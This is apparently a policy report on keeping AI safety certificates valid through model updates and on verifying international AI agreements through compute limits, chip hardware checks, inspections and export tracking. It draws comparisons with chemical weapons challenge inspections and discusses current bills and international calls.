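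Speed adds to the pressure because delaying a launch by a month can cost a developer far more than the audit, so the developer will prefer a firm that promises an answer in a week. A regulator can limit the damage by fixing a minimum set of tests or giving every auditor the same deadline. A government examiner would not face this competition, but Sexton warns that it might have little reason to hurry. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

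### When an update ends a certificate

A certificate describes the product that the assessor examined, but AI products change often. METR spent eleven weeks on its Anthropic assessment. In that time, a developer that updated its model every six weeks would replace the assessed version at least once.

A model's safeguards and surrounding software can change, as well as its weights. Anthropic altered Fable 5's cyber filter in June and its biology filter in August, and either change could have made an earlier finding about the safeguards out of date. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted by EconoTimes, notes that better surrounding software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A test of the model alone might therefore understate what an attacker could do with it.

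Cloud services have the same difficulty. Under rules FedRAMP introduced in 2025, providers can carry out routine maintenance without notice, but must report moderate changes afterwards and announce major ones in advance. A certifier of AI models could base its response to a change on which certified claim the change might undermine.

| Event | Claims in doubt | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
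| The developer retrains the model | All of them | Full tests before release |
| The developer loosens a filter | Safeguards | Repeat the misuse tests before the change |
| The model gets new tools | Abilities, and safeguards for the new tools | Repeat both sets of tests with the tools |
| Someone publishes a serious jailbreak | Safeguards | Suspend that claim until a retest |

A certificate with separate claims would make this practical, because a new biology filter would not require retesting the model's hacking skills. Automated tests could produce initial results within hours, much as FedRAMP 20x uses them to recheck cloud services. People could then review the uncertain cases.

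Someone also has to notice the change. If the developer decides what counts as major, it has an incentive to classify its updates as routine. Assessors inside the company could see the change directly, but only while they have access, and Transluce's pilot ends after six weeks.

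## Verifying AI agreements between countries

Outside assessors need a company's permission unless a government compels it to cooperate, which a government could in principle do, but nobody can compel a powerful country in the same way. If the United States and China agreed to limit dangerous AI models, each would want proof that the other was complying, and neither would want foreign inspectors near its best models. They have no such agreement, but verification research could affect whether they ever sign one. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, notes that new ways of verifying missiles helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces possible.

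### What one country needs to know about another

Most proposals start with computing power because it is hard to hide. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, while the code and data take up little space. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four questions about a country's large-scale computing:

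1. Did the declared computations happen as the country says they did?
2. Did those computations follow the agreed rules?
3. Did the declared data centres also do something undeclared?
4. Does the country have other data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that it has not declared?

A country that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 30% of the time, the country will choose the data centre, and the agreement's overall chance of detecting cheating will be about 30%.

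Suppose two countries agree that any training run above 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, must pause at set points to test the model's skill at hacking and designing pathogens. Training may continue only if the model passes. A leading Nvidia chip from 2023 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so a run at the threshold would take about 29,000 of these chips 100 days. A cheating government would have to hide this computation, though faster chips would reduce the number needed.

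### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. A country could in theory answer all four questions with any one of them, and it could use several at once.

Security features built into the chips would give the most direct evidence. A chip could sign a record of the code and data that produced a model, and a feature called secure boot could stop its owner from running system software that skips the record. Inspectors would then see whether a run had passed 10^26 operations and whether it had paused for the tests. But the country under inspection owns the chips and can take them apart in a laboratory. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Owners usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

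Network taps are separate devices that record a random sample of the data passing between chips. They could reveal a training run in a cluster that its owner had declared as serving customers. But for taps to capture all the traffic, engineers would have to redesign hardware that manufacturers often package with the chips. Taps also reveal little if the traffic is encrypted and the owner keeps the key.

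Analog sensors measure a data centre's power use, heat or electromagnetic signals. Inspectors can use these measurements to estimate how much computing took place and compare it with the declared amount. The estimates have a margin of error, which matters most for countries with many chips. If the margin is 5%, a country with 600,000 chips could secretly use 30,000 of them, enough to complete a forbidden training run in under 100 days.

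Whistleblower programmes work better when more people would have to keep a violation secret. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a forbidden run, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%. With a hand-picked team of 20, it would be 18%. Governments can make reporting less likely by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely, and AI is reducing the number of engineers a project needs.

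Interviews could expose people who would never volunteer information, because groups struggle to keep a false story consistent. Inspectors would ask about a narrow set of agreed subjects, such as whether a run paused on the declared dates. Well-prepared staff might still lie successfully.

National intelligence agencies are especially useful for finding hidden data centres because they can use satellites, intercepted messages and informants without the other country's cooperation. But they may miss a well-disguised site, and third countries may be unable to check their accusations.

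These methods reinforce one another to some extent. A government that wanted to tamper with thousands of chips would need technicians to do it, and each technician is another possible informant.

All six layers are designed mainly for large-scale computing, so a country could comply with the 10^26 rule and still build a dangerous model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the computing used to train it. A developer could also train a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Proving that a training run paused for tests also does not improve the tests themselves.

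### Existing hardware and new devices

The Oxford report compares what countries could verify today with what they could verify after five years of serious effort. They could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources, for example in a joint institution. They could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, such as the 10^26 rule, but could after those five years. They also could not yet verify a system that detects AI emergencies, but might be able to by then. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would still be hard to verify, partly because no military wants its weapons examined.

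Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Seven of them bear directly on the example.

| Mechanism | Use under the 10^26 rule | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Counts the chips at a known site | Currently deployable |
| Power monitoring | Finds large sites, but cannot reliably tell AI training from other heavy computing | Currently deployable for coarse detection |
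| Chip register | Shows whether chips have gone missing after leaving the factory | Near-term |
| Location checks by software | Show roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Counting operations on the chip | Shows whether a run has passed the threshold | Requires R&D |
| Proof of training | Shows that the declared run produced the declared model | Requires R&D |
| Shared cryptographic control | Stops a large run from starting until several governments approve it | Speculative |

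Existing hardware is therefore much better at locating and counting chips than at showing what they do. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, and puts the total at six to eight years or more. The Oxford report is more optimistic because one of its schemes does not depend on new AI chips replacing old ones. Under that scheme, countries would install narrow-purpose verification devices in data centres and build a separate data centre that both sides had checked.

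Waiting also risks losing leverage over chipmakers. Governments can demand special features in chips only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones, and Ansari thinks this leverage could erode by about 2032 in a pessimistic case or 2036 in an optimistic one. Yet Baker and colleagues identified only $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading family of verification devices, and an expected $2 million to $10 million more for related work announced in 2025. This funding is well short of the "serious effort" on which the five-year forecast depends.

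### Checking a computation without revealing it

Inspectors can't confirm a test result without some access to the model, but a developer that hands over the weights has given away the product. Both Ansari and Baker and colleagues describe ways around this. A combined procedure might work as follows:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and gives the inspectors a hash of each saved version. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, but it does not reveal the file's contents.
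2. The inspectors later choose stretches of the training run at random.
3. The developer loads the saved weights, code and data for those stretches into a "trusted cluster". The inspectors supply and guard its chips, while the developer controls everything that leaves the building.
4. The cluster repeats the chosen stretches, compares the results with the saved versions and runs the agreed tests.
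5. Only a short answer leaves the cluster, such as "pass" or "fail".

Checking randomly chosen stretches of the run reduces the computing that inspectors have to repeat. If the developer had faked 5% of the run, repeating 60 random stretches would expose the fakery about 95% of the time. If the run had 10,000 stretches of equal length, those 60 would take only 0.6% of the original computing. But a repeated computation may match the original only approximately, so inspectors have to allow small differences, and a dishonest developer may be able to construct false results that fall within them. Researchers have not fully solved this problem. The procedure also covers only the declared run, so inspectors need other methods to find a secret one.

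Another approach, Confidential Computing, uses hardware that lets two parties combine encrypted data for one approved program. UK AISI has piloted it with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Ansari notes that current versions on AI chips do not support work spread across several chips, so they cannot be used to check a whole frontier training run.

If a check returns only "fail," the accused country can't see what went wrong and will suspect a trick. Human auditors could investigate further, but they would remember what they saw. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents might eventually do this work, since the inspected country could have the agents' memory wiped afterwards. Both countries would first have to trust the agents.

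### Chemical weapons inspections at 12 hours' notice

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, contains the best-known procedure for a fast inspection in another country. Its article *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* allows any member to demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory. The treaty's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop a frivolous or abusive request. Stopping one requires the votes of three-quarters of the Council's members, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part.

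The timetable comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

| Time | Latest point at which the step must happen |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before inspectors arrive in the country | The host learns which site they want to see |
| 12 hours after arrival | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 36 hours after arrival | The host has brought the inspectors to the edge of the site |
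| 108 hours after arrival | The host lets them in |
| 84 hours after they get in | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |

A host that uses every hour it is allowed can therefore keep inspectors out for five days after learning of the visit. Most of the delay comes from negotiations over the site's boundary, which can last 72 hours. Access to a chemical plant the country has already declared is much quicker. The host must bring inspectors to the boundary within 24 hours of their arrival, and the briefing before they enter may last no more than three hours.

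Inside the site, the host may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons by removing papers, covering equipment and logging off computers. But it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it hides has nothing to do with the alleged violation. Inspectors may check vehicles leaving the site, except personal passenger cars, and they may not search people.

### A right that no state has used

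No country has ever requested a challenge inspection, despite serious allegations. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US-led coalition should have requested one in 2018 instead of launching air strikes. More recently, the United States concluded that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024. It responded with sanctions, according to its *Statement at the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. In September 2026, The National (2026) reported that the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), was still seeking clarification from Sudan.

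One likely reason is that a challenge inspection is a public accusation. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks reckless, and the council can consider charging it for some of the cost. Trapp, who helped develop the inspection procedures, reports in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) that governments settled a range of problems more quietly, through informal clarification and technical assistance. These methods worked well until the attacks in Syria divided the members.

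The unused right to request a challenge inspection may still have deterred some violations, but nobody can measure that. Keeping inspectors ready also costs money. The treaty's members have asked the OPCW to improve its readiness for challenge inspections (OPCW, 2025). In November 2026 the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its share, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026).

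An AI agreement should not depend on one country publicly accusing another. Routine inspections of randomly chosen sites involve no accusation, and they keep the inspectors in practice. Countries could then reserve challenge inspections for undeclared sites.

### Copied weights and erased evidence

Five days is more than enough time to remove an AI model from a data centre or erase it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second could send abroad in about 27 minutes. An employee could also carry it out on a drive in a coat pocket, which inspectors under the chemical weapons rules could not search. Erasing the model can be even quicker, because deleting the key to an encrypted file makes its contents unreadable.

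Chemical inspectors can test soil and air for traces of a banned substance, but a finished computation leaves no such residue. The 29,000 chips in the example, along with their power lines and cooling equipment, would be hard to remove, and inspectors would probably notice lorries carrying them away. An inspection at short notice could therefore expose a hidden data centre but might reveal little about what it had been computing.

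Inspectors need the evidence to exist before a dispute begins. Developers could provide it by depositing hashes of their saved weights during training, if inspectors stored the hashes outside the country. A developer could still destroy the weights, but inspectors could use the hashes to detect whether it had replaced them with a harmless set. The agreement could treat missing records as a violation, so that destroying evidence would bring no advantage. It could also require a country to preserve all its records as soon as it received notice of an inspection.

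Checks during training also matter more than checks afterwards because the country can stop the run if a model fails its tests. After training, the finished weights may have leaked, and no inspection can then prove that every copy is gone.

### Confidence, secrecy and control

How much intrusion a country will accept depends on what it expects to learn about the other side. Counting chips reveals the size of a data centre, which satellites may already have shown. Network taps and sensors are more worrying, because a hostile government could build spying or sabotage tools into them. Baker and colleagues propose that both countries agree on one simple, open design and take apart a random sample of the devices. This could work, but it adds years of preparation.

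Chips that run only with a valid licence would both provide strong assurance that a country is complying with an agreement and enforce it. They would also let whoever issues the licences switch off another country's AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has no comparable power over reactors. Countries that import their chips would have good reason to reject this arrangement, especially after the shutdown of Fable 5 in June.

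A more modest standard seems achievable. Ansari argues that verification hardware need not withstand every attack by a state, as long as attacks leave marks that inspectors can find later. A government can break into a few chips in a laboratory, but breaking into 29,000 without leaving traces would be harder. This standard suits rules with a wide margin of safety, but it would be inadequate if a single undetected run could cause a catastrophe.

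Early agreements could start with chip counts, routine inspections and protected ways for staff to report violations, because these need the least new technology. These measures would catch careless violators and make cheating harder for careful ones, but they would not give a government enough confidence to stop its own frontier research while a rival might be continuing in secret.

### Chip location rules, the Paris Call and the UN proposal

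The hardware check closest to becoming law concerns where exported chips end up. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have got around the rules. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that they brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, about 15 times the number in the example.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require exporters to use a mechanism for detecting such diversion. The options include inspections, statements by companies and "pings", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). With a ping, a server at a known location sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so

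distance from the server ≤ speed of light × response time / 2.

If a chip said to be in Singapore answers a server there within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in Beijing. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. To fake a chip's location, a smuggler would have to extract its secret key and have another computer in Singapore answer in its place. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up and maintaining a software-based system would cost under $1 million over several years.

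The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could implement them. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

The version a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among the mechanisms. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" audits when they should be random or at very short notice. The objection is sound, because a smuggler who knows the date can bring the chips back for the audit. On 8 December, AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the House's annual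 defence bill included the act and that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

Even if the act becomes law, it will control only one country's exports. It will not cover chips that China makes itself, and a ping does not reveal what a chip is computing.

International commitments are much vaguer. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The alerts could take warnings beyond the national offices that now receive incident reports. The text sets no deadlines or common risk limits, so an inspector would have almost nothing to verify. The United States, China,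 Google and Meta did not sign. Even close allies have not settled whether British testers may see a model while the American government is reviewing it.

Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, by November 2027, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). If the five years of serious effort described in the Oxford report began now, countries could not verify rules on data-centre computing until late 2031. A framework that met Guterres's deadline would therefore have to rely at first on inspectors, chip counts and people willing to talk. It could set dates for adding the devices.
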